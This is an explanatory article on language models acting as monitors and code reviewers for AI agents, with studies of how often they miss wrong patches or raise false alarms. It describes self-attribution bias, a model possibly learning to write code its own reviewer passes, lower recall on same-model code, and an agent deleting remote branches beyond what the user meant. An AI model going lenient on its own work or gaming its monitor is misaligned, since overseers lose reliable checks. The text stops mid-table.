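# Language models as monitors of their own agents: how reliable self-review is for code approval and tool-call safety

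## What it means for a language model to check an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell that runs commands, a web browser or an email account. Agents write code and run commands faster than people can read them, so developers also use language models to do some of the review. A model in this role, called a monitor, receives an action or a piece of code and returns a score or a decision to allow or block it. Often the monitor is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one from the same company. How useful its verdict is depends on the model, on where the action appears in the text the monitor reads, and on whether the action has already run.

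### The agent loop

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about Anthropic's Claude-based coding agent, describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project. Developers keep some branches on their own machines (local branches) and share others through a server (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select among them and issued a command to delete the matches, but the user may have meant only the local ones.

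*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle behind such an episode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final reply or requests a tool call by writing structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness, not the model, carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies to the user instead of requesting another call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

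In the branch incident, one call would fetch the list and a later one would contain the deletion command. Git, the version-control program, deletes a branch through an option on the command normally used to upload work: `git push origin --delete`, followed by the branch's name. A check can take place after the model writes this command and before the harness runs it.

Agents also produce code that outlasts the session. Suppose the same user asks for a script that removes only branches whose work is already in the main version. The agent edits a few files, and the line changes together form a patch, or diff. The agent then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Reviewers comment on the diff line by line, and automated tests and code scans run against it. A project can require both the review and the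 automated checks before anyone merges.

### User turns and assistant turns

A chat model receives its prompt as a conversation with labelled parts. Anthropic trains its models on conversations in which user and assistant turns alternate. The assistant turns contain what the model wrote, including its tool calls, and the user turns contain what came from outside. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that the harness returns a tool's output inside a user message, although no person typed it. Some other interfaces give tool results their own role. In Anthropic's format, the list of branches therefore reaches Claude in a user message, while the deletion command appears in an assistant turn as Claude's own words.

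(Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, tool calls included. Research on monitors mostly needs the narrow sense, one block of text under one label.)

Codex sends the conversation history with every request, including earlier messages and tool calls. If the user later asks whether the deletion was safe, the model receives its own command as text, labelled as its own. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so in a long session the harness may have replaced the early part of the history with a summary. The model may then have to judge an early action from a summary of it.

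### Three ways to arrange the judging

The simplest arrangement is to ask the agent to review its own action in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions. In same-turn review, a single prompt asks the model to write a patch and then rate it within the same reply. In previous-turn review, the patch appears in an earlier assistant reply, and the user then asks for a rating. Both are easy to build. The follow-up question also needs little extra computation, even after a long session, because a provider can reuse its earlier computation when a new prompt begins exactly as an old one did. The drawback is self-attribution bias, a tendency to judge an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

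The same model can also judge an action in a fresh context. The harness opens a new conversation and places the command or patch in a user turn for review. In Khullar and colleagues' version for code, the prompt contains a stated problem, a proposed patch, and instructions to rate the patch's correctness from 1 to 10, with a rubric for each band of scores. Nothing in the layout marks the patch as the model's own work. The monitor receives only what the harness passes along, so the harness must include the user's request as well as the action. A reviewer given only the deletion command could not tell whether the user had asked for it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's code reviewer, in which the code writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Reviewing in a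 fresh context and reviewing in the same conversation both count as self-monitoring, since the model that produced the action also judges it.

A different model can also review the action, though in practice this can overlap with review by the same model in a fresh context. Anthropic's post describes a check that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a user whose agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6 would in effect have self-monitoring in a fresh context. OpenAI's Auto-review hands certain commands to a separate agent in its own model call. Its developers, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. This is a reason to separate the two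 jobs, largely regardless of which model reviews, but it doesn't show that a second copy of the same model reviews as well as an unrelated one.

### When the check runs

A monitor that checks a command before it runs can catch a deletion before any data is lost. If the monitor blocks the command, the harness can return the refusal to the agent as the result of the tool call, and the agent can try another approach or ask the user. Each check delays the agent, so deployed systems let many routine actions run without one.

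In a pre-merge check, the clean-up script is reviewed before it is merged. The reviewer has the whole diff and may be able to open the rest of the project and run the code. The main version does not change until somebody merges the script.

A monitor can review what an agent did by reading the record afterward. OpenAI uses such a monitor on its staff's coding agents. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, it had reviewed tens of millions of recorded runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which the company triggered with deliberate tests. Faster processing could eventually let the monitor check actions before the agent takes them.

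A late alarm can still be useful if the action can be undone. Git's *Remote Branches* explains that deleting a remote branch removes only a pointer and that the server generally keeps the underlying data until a clean-up process runs, so recovery is often easy. An email sent outside the organization with a confidential file attached can't be recovered this way. The branch example also shows that people can disagree about what counts as harm, since Anthropic classes the same deletion as irreversible and destructive. Someone has to decide how to label each action before anyone can calculate an error rate.

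### Counting the mistakes

Once actions or patches have been labeled good or bad, a monitor's errors can be divided into two kinds. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad items that the monitor approves. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of good items that it rejects. Recall is the share of bad items that it catches, which equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad.

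The difference matters most when harm is rare. In an invented example, an agent performs 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and its monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | about 118 | about 9,882 | 10,000 |

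Two harmful actions run. Of the roughly 118 alarms only 18 are real, which makes the precision about 15%, and a person who follows up every alarm will find nothing wrong in about 17 out of 20. The general formula, with *p* for the share of actions that are harmful, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, is

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is 0.002, so nearly all actions are harmless and even a small *f* produces many false alarms. Catching every harmful action would raise precision only to about 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 64%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here because the monitor in the table scores about 99.0%, while one that approved everything would score 99.8%.

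Another remedy is to send the monitor fewer harmless actions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review, also for 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files the agent may change and its network access. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. If all 20 harmful actions in the invented case were among 720 reviewed ones, the same monitor would raise about seven false alarms instead of 100, and its precision would be 72%. That assumption is generous, because harmful actions inside the sandbox would never reach the reviewer. The snapshot doesn't show how many actions were harmful, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate or precision. The seven denials could all be right or all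 be wrong, and the 713 approvals could include any number of harmful actions.

Many monitors return a score, and the operator picks the threshold for approval. Suppose a monitor gives three sound patches 9, 8 and 6 out of 10, and two faulty ones 7 and 3. Approving scores of 8 or more stops both faulty patches but also rejects a sound one. Approving scores of 6 or more passes all the sound patches and one faulty one. No threshold gets all five right. A monitor that answers only yes or no also has a threshold, implicit in its instructions, and telling it to block when in doubt moves that threshold. Which error to prefer depends on the job. For their code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to gain precision, reasoning that developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

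To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random good item above a random bad one, with ties counting as half. The five patches make six pairs of a sound and a faulty patch, and the sound one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (Where the score measures risk, the bad item should come out higher.)

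AUROC measures only ranking. It does not depend on how rare harm is, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. It also stays the same when all the scores shift together. If the monitor became more lenient and gave all five patches one more point, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but the faulty patch that used to score 7 would now meet a threshold of 8. This matters in practice when the test material differs from the real work. An off-policy test uses fixed actions from another source, while an on-policy test uses actions the monitored model has just produced. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who set thresholds using off-policy tests may miss their intended recall or precision once a model starts to judge its own output.

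### Where the practice came from

Language models were first used as judges to reduce the need for human graders. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had language models compare chatbot answers and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But in a small test on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including at least one where it could solve the problem when asked separately. When it was given a reference solution, it failed in only three. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to confirm this.

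In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model specifically to critique code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written code and ranked critiques of it, and OpenAI used those rankings to train CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, though the models reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. CriticGPT reviewed short snippets and could not search the projects they came from. OpenAI's later code reviewer can search the whole repository and run the code.

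## How a language model reviews code before it is merged

OpenAI's code reviewer checks every pull request inside the company, and engineers can also run it from the command line before they upload anything. Trębacz and colleagues trained it as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same models that write the code. Many companies now have a similar arrangement. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

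### What the reviewer receives

The simplest input is the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. Most earlier attempts at automated review worked this way. This is fast, but the diff leaves out the unchanged code that the new lines depend on.

Suppose the clean-up script from the branch example calls an existing helper function to get a list of merged branches, then deletes each one. Git counts the main branch as merged into itself, so the script will try to delete main unless the helper filters it out. Whether it does depends on a file that the patch doesn't touch, so a reviewer with only the diff has to guess. Guessing wrong means raising a false alarm or missing a serious bug. A reviewer with the whole repository can open the file and check. If it can also run code, it can run the script in a scratch project with three branches and see which ones are left.

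Searching the repository can rule out a false alarm or confirm a real bug, so better access can raise both precision and recall. Moving the threshold for reporting a bug only raises one at the expense of the other. OpenAI saw both improve with more access when people assessed reviews of recent commits from popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and permission to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

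Public benchmarks, which used models from around the end of 2025, show more mixed results. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,505 verified review comments on 200 pull requests and judged that about half needed only the diff. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the diff and the pull request's title and description, found 42.9% of the issues with a precision of 8.7%. Inside Claude Code, where it could search the project, its precision rose to 39.9% but its recall fell to 10.1%. In the same software, GPT-5.2's recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%, while its precision rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%. These changes are partly a threshold effect, because the agents commented far less often (for Claude, about 0.09 comments per patch instead of 1.7). Models also wrote most of the reference comments, which engineers then checked, so the scores partly measure agreement with what such models tend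 to notice.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests. Given the diff and a short summary, the models detected only 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when the prompt contained more material from the project. But Kumar chose that material in advance, and even the fullest prompt ran to only about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments that models read. The result is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer that looks things up when it has a question. *AACR-Bench* challenges OpenAI's result more seriously, since its agents could search freely. Access to the repository seems to help only when the model and its harness use it well.

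A reviewer sometimes needs information that isn't in the code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a one-line change that renames a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The code still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. OpenAI addresses this with a written rule in `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions for agents. In its tests, the reviewer made 98% of the required project-specific findings with such rules and 58.3% without them, although broad rules easily produced noise.

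*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. On ten constructed changes that contained a problem, a model with no project knowledge fully identified three. It identified eight when it had an old human review discussion of the same issue, and all ten when it had a rule based on that discussion. On ten matching changes without the problem, it made unwarranted demands in four cases with no project knowledge, six with the discussion and four with the rule. The rule improved detection without adding unwarranted demands, though ten cases are very few. Even with good rules, a reviewer may not know what the developer intended, and Trębacz said in a talk on the Codex reviewer that it still has to make some calculated guesses.

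### From suspicion to comment

A model may be able to catch faults in code written by a model like itself because finding one fault can be easier than avoiding all of them. An agent writing the clean-up script has to get every step right, but a reviewer can reject it with one specific suspicion, such as "this list may contain main", and one check that confirms it. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation the code's author used. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms.

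Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its own reviewer, describes the steps more explicitly. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their candidate findings against how the code behaves. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines. A label marks each comment as a bug to fix before merging, a minor point or a bug that predates the pull request. A review takes 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25.

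Neither product approves the code. Anthropic's check always ends with a neutral status, so by default it can't block a merge, and OpenAI describes Codex as an additional reviewer alongside tests and required approvals. So developers have to infer approval from the absence of comments. That absence may mean that the code is sound, that the reviewer missed a bug, or that it detected something but withheld it. Relying on the reviewer as verification is therefore risky, but Trębacz said in her talk that people had already started to do so.

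Asada and colleagues recorded how often a reviewer decides not to mention something. At the Japanese company GA technologies, they run a system called Kleene, which works inside a developer's coding agent and checks changes before the developer opens a pull request. They call this self-review because the developer who made the change requests it, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Kleene starts three types of reviewer, each in a fresh context.

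A Kleene reviewer may report a problem only if it judges that the problem could cause a production fault or future maintenance costs, that it would affect others who write the same pattern, and that the evidence would persuade the developer. Over 65 days in 2026, the reviewers wrote 13,287 candidate comments, of which 7,697 met all three conditions. The records don't show whether the other 42% should have been withheld. Developers can't see those comments, so they wouldn't see the valid ones that a lenient reviewer withheld.

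### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's rule for the same decision is a formula. The reviewer should make the comments that maximize

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

where *P* is a probability and *C* a cost. *C*(saved) is the harm that a correct comment prevents, and *C*(checking) is the time a person spends finding out whether the comment is right.

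Here is an invented case, with all costs in minutes of developers' time. A bug would take 120 minutes to repair later, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm costs another 20 in distraction and lost trust. If the comment has a 50% chance of being right, it is worth 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes. At 20% it is worth 24 − 10 − 16 = −2 minutes, and the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even probability is

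[*C*(checking) + *C*(false alarm)] / [*C*(saved) + *C*(false alarm)]

which here is 30/140, or about 21%. If the script might delete the main branch and cost the team 2,000 minutes, the break-even point drops to 1.5%, so even a faint suspicion is worth reporting. A spelling mistake that would cost two minutes isn't worth a comment even when the reviewer is certain. OpenAI lets teams shift this balance through instructions, from reporting only the most critical problems to reporting as many as possible.

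The formula works only if the reviewer's probabilities are roughly right. Suppose the model tends to underestimate the risk of bugs in code that resembles its own, and puts the chance of a bug at 15% when it is really 50%. It then leaves out a comment worth 40 minutes.

A reviewer can also provide a training signal. A model writes code, an automated check scores it, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. No developer has to read the check's complaints, so *C*(checking) is close to zero, and a false alarm only lowers the score of some acceptable code. A missed error matters more, because training may then reward it. If the invented figure for a false alarm falls to 5 minutes and the figure for checking falls to zero, the break-even probability falls from 21% to 4%.

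For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks during training. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer that serves developers often has to infer what they wanted. They warn against using one verifier for both jobs. The training version would give developers too many alarms, and a coding model trained too hard to pass its checks might learn to write overly cautious or stylized code. OpenAI therefore trains Codex to review code for people as a separate task.

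### What authors do with the comments

By October 2025 the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions developers left on comments were positive.

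These figures show that developers find the reviewer useful enough to act on, but a code change is weak evidence that a comment was right. A developer may make a harmless edit because that is quicker than arguing, or may ask Codex to handle the comment, so that the model that raised the complaint also accepts it. Trębacz and colleagues mention that Codex often assists with these changes. A developer may also ignore or put off a correct comment, so the lack of a change doesn't show that the comment was wrong. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge comments found it hard because the code wasn't theirs. Trębacz described cases in her own old code where she first thought a comment was wrong and found out only after an hour of investigation that Codex was right.

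Kleene's records have two further problems. The "fixed" label can mean either that a developer changed the code or that Kleene repaired it automatically. One change can also count in favor of several comments. Of 190 comments that cited a project rule and had a recorded change, 58 shared a file and line with another reviewer's comment that also had a recorded change.

Anthropic's figures have similar limits. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The first figure measures how much reviewing takes place. The second would miss any incorrect findings that engineers ignored instead of marking. The post also describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login system. The reviewer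 flagged it, and the engineer said they would not have caught it themselves. Catching one such bug can justify many reviews, but it doesn't show how many similar bugs the reviewer missed.

### Codex reviewing Codex

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model which reviews its own code might learn to write code its reviewer passes. To look for signs of this, they compare Codex-written and human-written pull requests by how often the reviewer raises problems that their authors act on. They conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective", and take this as a sign that oversight is "not being meaningfully weakened".

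In their other experiment, however, GPT-5.1-Codex consistently found a smaller share of known problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code. The problems came from an earlier review model's comments on OpenAI's code, which people had confirmed were correct. When GPT-5.1-Codex had less computation for the review, its recall also fell faster on Codex-written code.

The two results are compatible, because the rate at which authors act on comments is closer to precision than to recall. For example, a reviewer might flag 60 of 100 bugs in a batch of human-written pull requests and raise 60 false alarms, then flag 30 of 100 bugs in a Codex-written batch and raise 30 false alarms. If authors acted on every correct comment and no others, they would act on half the comments in both batches, although the reviewer missed 40 bugs in the first and 70 in the second. A drop in the number of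 comments might reveal the lower recall, but OpenAI's post doesn't say what share of human-written pull requests received comments, so the 36% has no baseline. The response rates also aren't quite equal, since 46% is about an eighth lower than 53%.

The recall test also probably overstates how many bugs the reviewer catches. It contains only bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer found and a person confirmed. It therefore leaves out bugs that the whole family of models tends to overlook, which are the most worrying ones when a model reviews its own code.

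None of this proves that Codex is lenient towards its own code. The reviewer has a separate task and isn't commenting in a conversation where it defends its own patch. Bugs in Codex-written code may simply be harder to find, perhaps because the agent has already run the tests and fixed the obvious ones. Trębacz and colleagues themselves suggest a difference in difficulty. A better test would plant the same kinds of bugs in code from Codex, from people and from an unrelated model, then have Codex and an unrelated reviewer check all of it. The shared model would be the likely cause if only the Codex reviewer did worse on Codex's code, but if both reviewers did worse on it, the likely cause would be the code itself.

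On this evidence, the reviewer still finds many real bugs in code from its own model. The stronger claim, that oversight has not meaningfully weakened, doesn't follow. The more direct measure shows a gap, and its cause is unknown. (Controlled tests with known wrong patches, which come next, get around some of these problems.)

### Reviewing in a loop

In 2026 some teams gave model reviewers a larger role. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews and keeps revising until all the agent reviewers approve. People may review the result but don't have to.

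A loop like this gives the agent many chances to fix real problems, but it also gives the reviewers many chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a certain flaw in each round, and nobody fixed it, the flaw would have about a 65% chance of getting through within ten independent rounds. Real rounds aren't independent and the agent does fix things between them, so the true figure could be much lower. Loops can also waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions an Anthropic pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

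Anthropic's Claude Code team has published a closer measure of harm, the share of merged pull requests that it had to revert, or undo. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes how a second agent reviews each diff in a fresh context before the pull request opens. More agents then look for bugs, verifiers vote on each finding, and unresolved findings block the merge. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

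The lower revert rate is better evidence than authors' responses to comments, because it depends on what happened after the merge. But it can't isolate the reviewer's effect. The same process includes automated tests, gradual releases and human approval for riskier changes, and the team can switch off a faulty feature without reverting the code. The total number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges doubled while the revert rate fell by 40%, there would be about 20% more reverts.

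Model review also doesn't necessarily reduce the workload of the people who remain responsible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may still save time, because the teams under the most pressure may be the quickest to adopt them.

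## How often code reviewers approve wrong patches and reject correct ones

Controlled studies can measure a miss rate directly because they use patches already labeled right or wrong. Many of these patches come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and a copy of the project and writes a patch. The benchmark counts the issue as solved if the patch passes a set of tests.

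### Passing the tests without being correct

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system solved 97% of the benchmark by September 2026. But a test suite checks only a sample of what a program should do, so *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible patches, which pass a given set of tests, from correct ones, which meet the requirement across all intended uses.

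*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests to find patches that are plausible but wrong. GPT-5 read each issue with its official fix and wrote extra tests, in particular for code around the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote subtly faulty variants of the fix and added tests to catch any that passed. The 30 best agents on the leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five.

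One case comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text first, because the function that starts the program accepts it only as text. Twenty-five agent patches leave out the conversion. They pass the original test, which uses the password `secret`, but fail the stronger test, which also tries a password that isn't text, such as a number.

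Whether these patches are wrong depends on how one reads the issue. They would cause an error on a site with a numeric password in its settings, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords. Other rejected patches have clearer faults. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes and only 7 as type mismatches like this one.

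A test based on the official fix can also fail a patch that solves the problem differently, for example because its error message has different wording. Yu and colleagues looked for such tests in all 500 tasks, found them in 53, and revised or removed them. The affected tasks make up 10.6% of the total. Yu and colleagues call this a false-negative rate, but the share of valid patches that the tests wrongly reject could be higher or lower.

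### Ninety patches, 810 reviews

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used the stronger tests to measure how often a model approves plausible but wrong patches. They drew 90 Django patches from the public submissions of many agents. All 90 passed the benchmark's original tests, but after a check of the labels, 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, the strongest, and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, writes and uses tools before it answers.

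Each review ran in a fresh context. The reviewer received the issue text and the project, with the patch applied as a single anonymous commit. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests. It had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix, the scoring tests or any messages from the agent that wrote the patch. The instructions allowed it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and other remarks went into a feedback field. Because the design hid authorship and the patches came from many agents, the study provides a baseline for review without the complication of leniency towards one's own work, which it doesn't measure.

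| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches approved (of 55) | Miss rate | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | False-alarm rate | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 | 67% | 2 | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 | 47% | 2 | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 | 45% | 2 | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 | 65% | 2 | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 | 60% | 3 | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 | 49% | 3 | 9% | $0.047 |
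| Haiku, low | 43 | 78% | 2 | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 | 64% | 7 | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 | 51% | 4 | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best setting approved 25 of the 55 wrong patches. Opus caught 11 more at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. It raised two false alarms at every effort level, whereas OpenAI found that extra computation for its reviewer mostly reduced false alarms. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 wrong patches, nearly as many as Opus at medium effort (29), for about a twelfth of the price.

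Opus at high effort has an AUROC of 0.74, far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues report for fresh-context ratings of other material. These patches are hard to judge by design, since every wrong one had already passed the benchmark's tests. Anthropic's multi-agent Code Review usually costs more than a hundred times as much as the most expensive setting here, so these miss rates may not apply to it.

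Before the main run, Shen and colleagues registered three predictions for Opus. The results supported two of them, that high effort would miss fewer wrong patches than low effort and that medium effort would miss at most 15 percentage points more than high effort. The third prediction, that medium effort would cost at least 30% less than high effort, failed because it cost only 20% less. The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

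Opus skipped its thinking step in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews and approved the patch in all 18. Twelve of those patches were correct, so part of Opus's low false-alarm rate may come from approving by default.

### What an approval is worth

A team that merges whatever its reviewer approves needs to know how many of the approved patches are correct. With *m* and *f* again for the miss and false-alarm rates, and *w* for the share of incoming patches that are wrong, the correct share of approved patches is

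(1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *wm*]

Shen and colleagues found that the stronger tests reject 16.7% of the agents' Django patches that pass the original tests. At that rate, 1,000 such patches would include 833 correct ones and 167 wrong ones. Opus at high effort rejected 2 of 35 correct patches and approved 25 of 55 wrong ones, so it would approve about 785 of the 833 correct patches and 76 of the 167 wrong ones. Of the patches it approved, 91.2% would be correct, compared with 83.3% with no reviewer, 87.5% with Opus at low effort and 90.9% at medium effort.

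With an improvement of eight points, the number of wrong patches that get merged falls by more than half, from 167 to 76. The reviewer also sends back about 48 correct patches, roughly one for every two wrong ones it stops.

Misses lower the share of approved patches that are correct far more than false alarms do. If Opus never rejected a correct patch, that share would rise only to 91.6%, while halving its miss rate would raise it to 95.4%. The share also depends on the quality of the incoming code. If half of the patches were wrong, only 67.5% of those Opus approved at high effort would be correct.

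### Disputed labels

These rates are accurate only if the labels are. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels after collecting the Opus reviews. They relabeled eight patches from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test checked an incidental detail of the official fix, such as the name of a helper function. They relabeled three from correct to wrong because the official fix handles some input that the patch doesn't. Under the original labels, Opus missed 72% of wrong patches at low effort and 55% at medium and high.

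Two of the three researchers have a stake in the subject. Shen develops Trust My Bot, software for running agents that has a model review every push of new code, and Zhang is a member of the project. The findings do little to promote the software, since the paper concludes that no setting is a strong gate. Their interest could matter most in the relabeling, because Shen made the final decision on each change and the changes lowered the miss rate in every setting. However, the registered predictions had the same outcomes under both sets of labels.

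It is harder to judge whether the issue calls for the behavior that the failing test checks. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for the wrong patches. It answered yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14, and the other three fail no test. As a reviewer at high effort, Opus had approved 1 of the 6, 17 of the 32 and 7 of the 14. Most of the wrong patches it approved may therefore have done what the issue asked.

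Without those 32 patches, the data no longer support either accuracy prediction for any model. For Opus, this is mainly because the sample is small. Its miss rate on the remaining 23 patches still falls by about 22 points, as before, from 57% at low effort to 35% at high effort. But the 95% confidence interval now runs from a 44-point drop to a 1-point rise, so the difference could be due to chance, and even if it isn't, a 35% miss rate is high.

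If the 32 patches were counted as correct, the reviewer would still have made mistakes. Opus at high effort rejected 15 of them, which would raise its false-alarm rate from 2 in 35 (6%) to 17 in 67 (25%).

The verdict on the 32 also came from Opus, one of the models under test. If Opus reads issues narrowly, it will approve patches that do too little and later conclude that the issue didn't ask for more. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model classifying the cases may share the reviewer's blind spots and recommend that people redo the classification.

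The written reviews show that many errors were disagreements about which defects matter. Across all nine settings, reviewers approved a wrong patch 290 times, and in 111 of those approvals the feedback named the defect that makes the patch wrong. Reviewers rejected a correct patch 27 times, and 18 of those rejections cited a real defect that the official fix shares. (Models classified these reviews, and nobody checked the classifications.) A developer who reads the feedback on approved patches would learn about many defects that an automatic gate acting only on the verdict would let through.

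### When the reviewer remembers the official fix

Every issue in SWE-bench Verified predates 2024, so a current model may have seen the official fix during training. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving Opus only the text of an issue and asking it to write the official fix. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that weren't already in the issue, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all of them. Kadam notes that OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on the benchmark in February 2026 because of such contamination.

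Opus approved wrong patches more often when it fully recalled the issue's correct fix than when it recalled only part of it. At high effort, it approved 57% of wrong patches with full recall and 31% with partial recall. At medium effort, the figures were 64% and 27%. Shen and colleagues also had models flag the reviews in which memory of the fix seemed decisive or appeared in the final reasons. Opus approved 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews and 46% in the others.

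A reviewer that remembers the fix may approve a patch because it resembles the fix, without checking it properly against the issue. This could happen with one of the password patches, which is almost identical to the official fix apart from the missing conversion. Miss rates could therefore be different on new private code, which a model can't have memorized. But the evidence is only an association. The issues that Opus remembers may simply have faults that are harder to detect, and nine of the 67 issues changed groups when Shen and colleagues repeated the recall test. They didn't run the test on Sonnet or Haiku.

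### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite problem, which they call overcorrection. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running any code. There were three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

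The table gives the results for one of the benchmarks, HumanEval, in percent.

| Model | False alarms: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Misses: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
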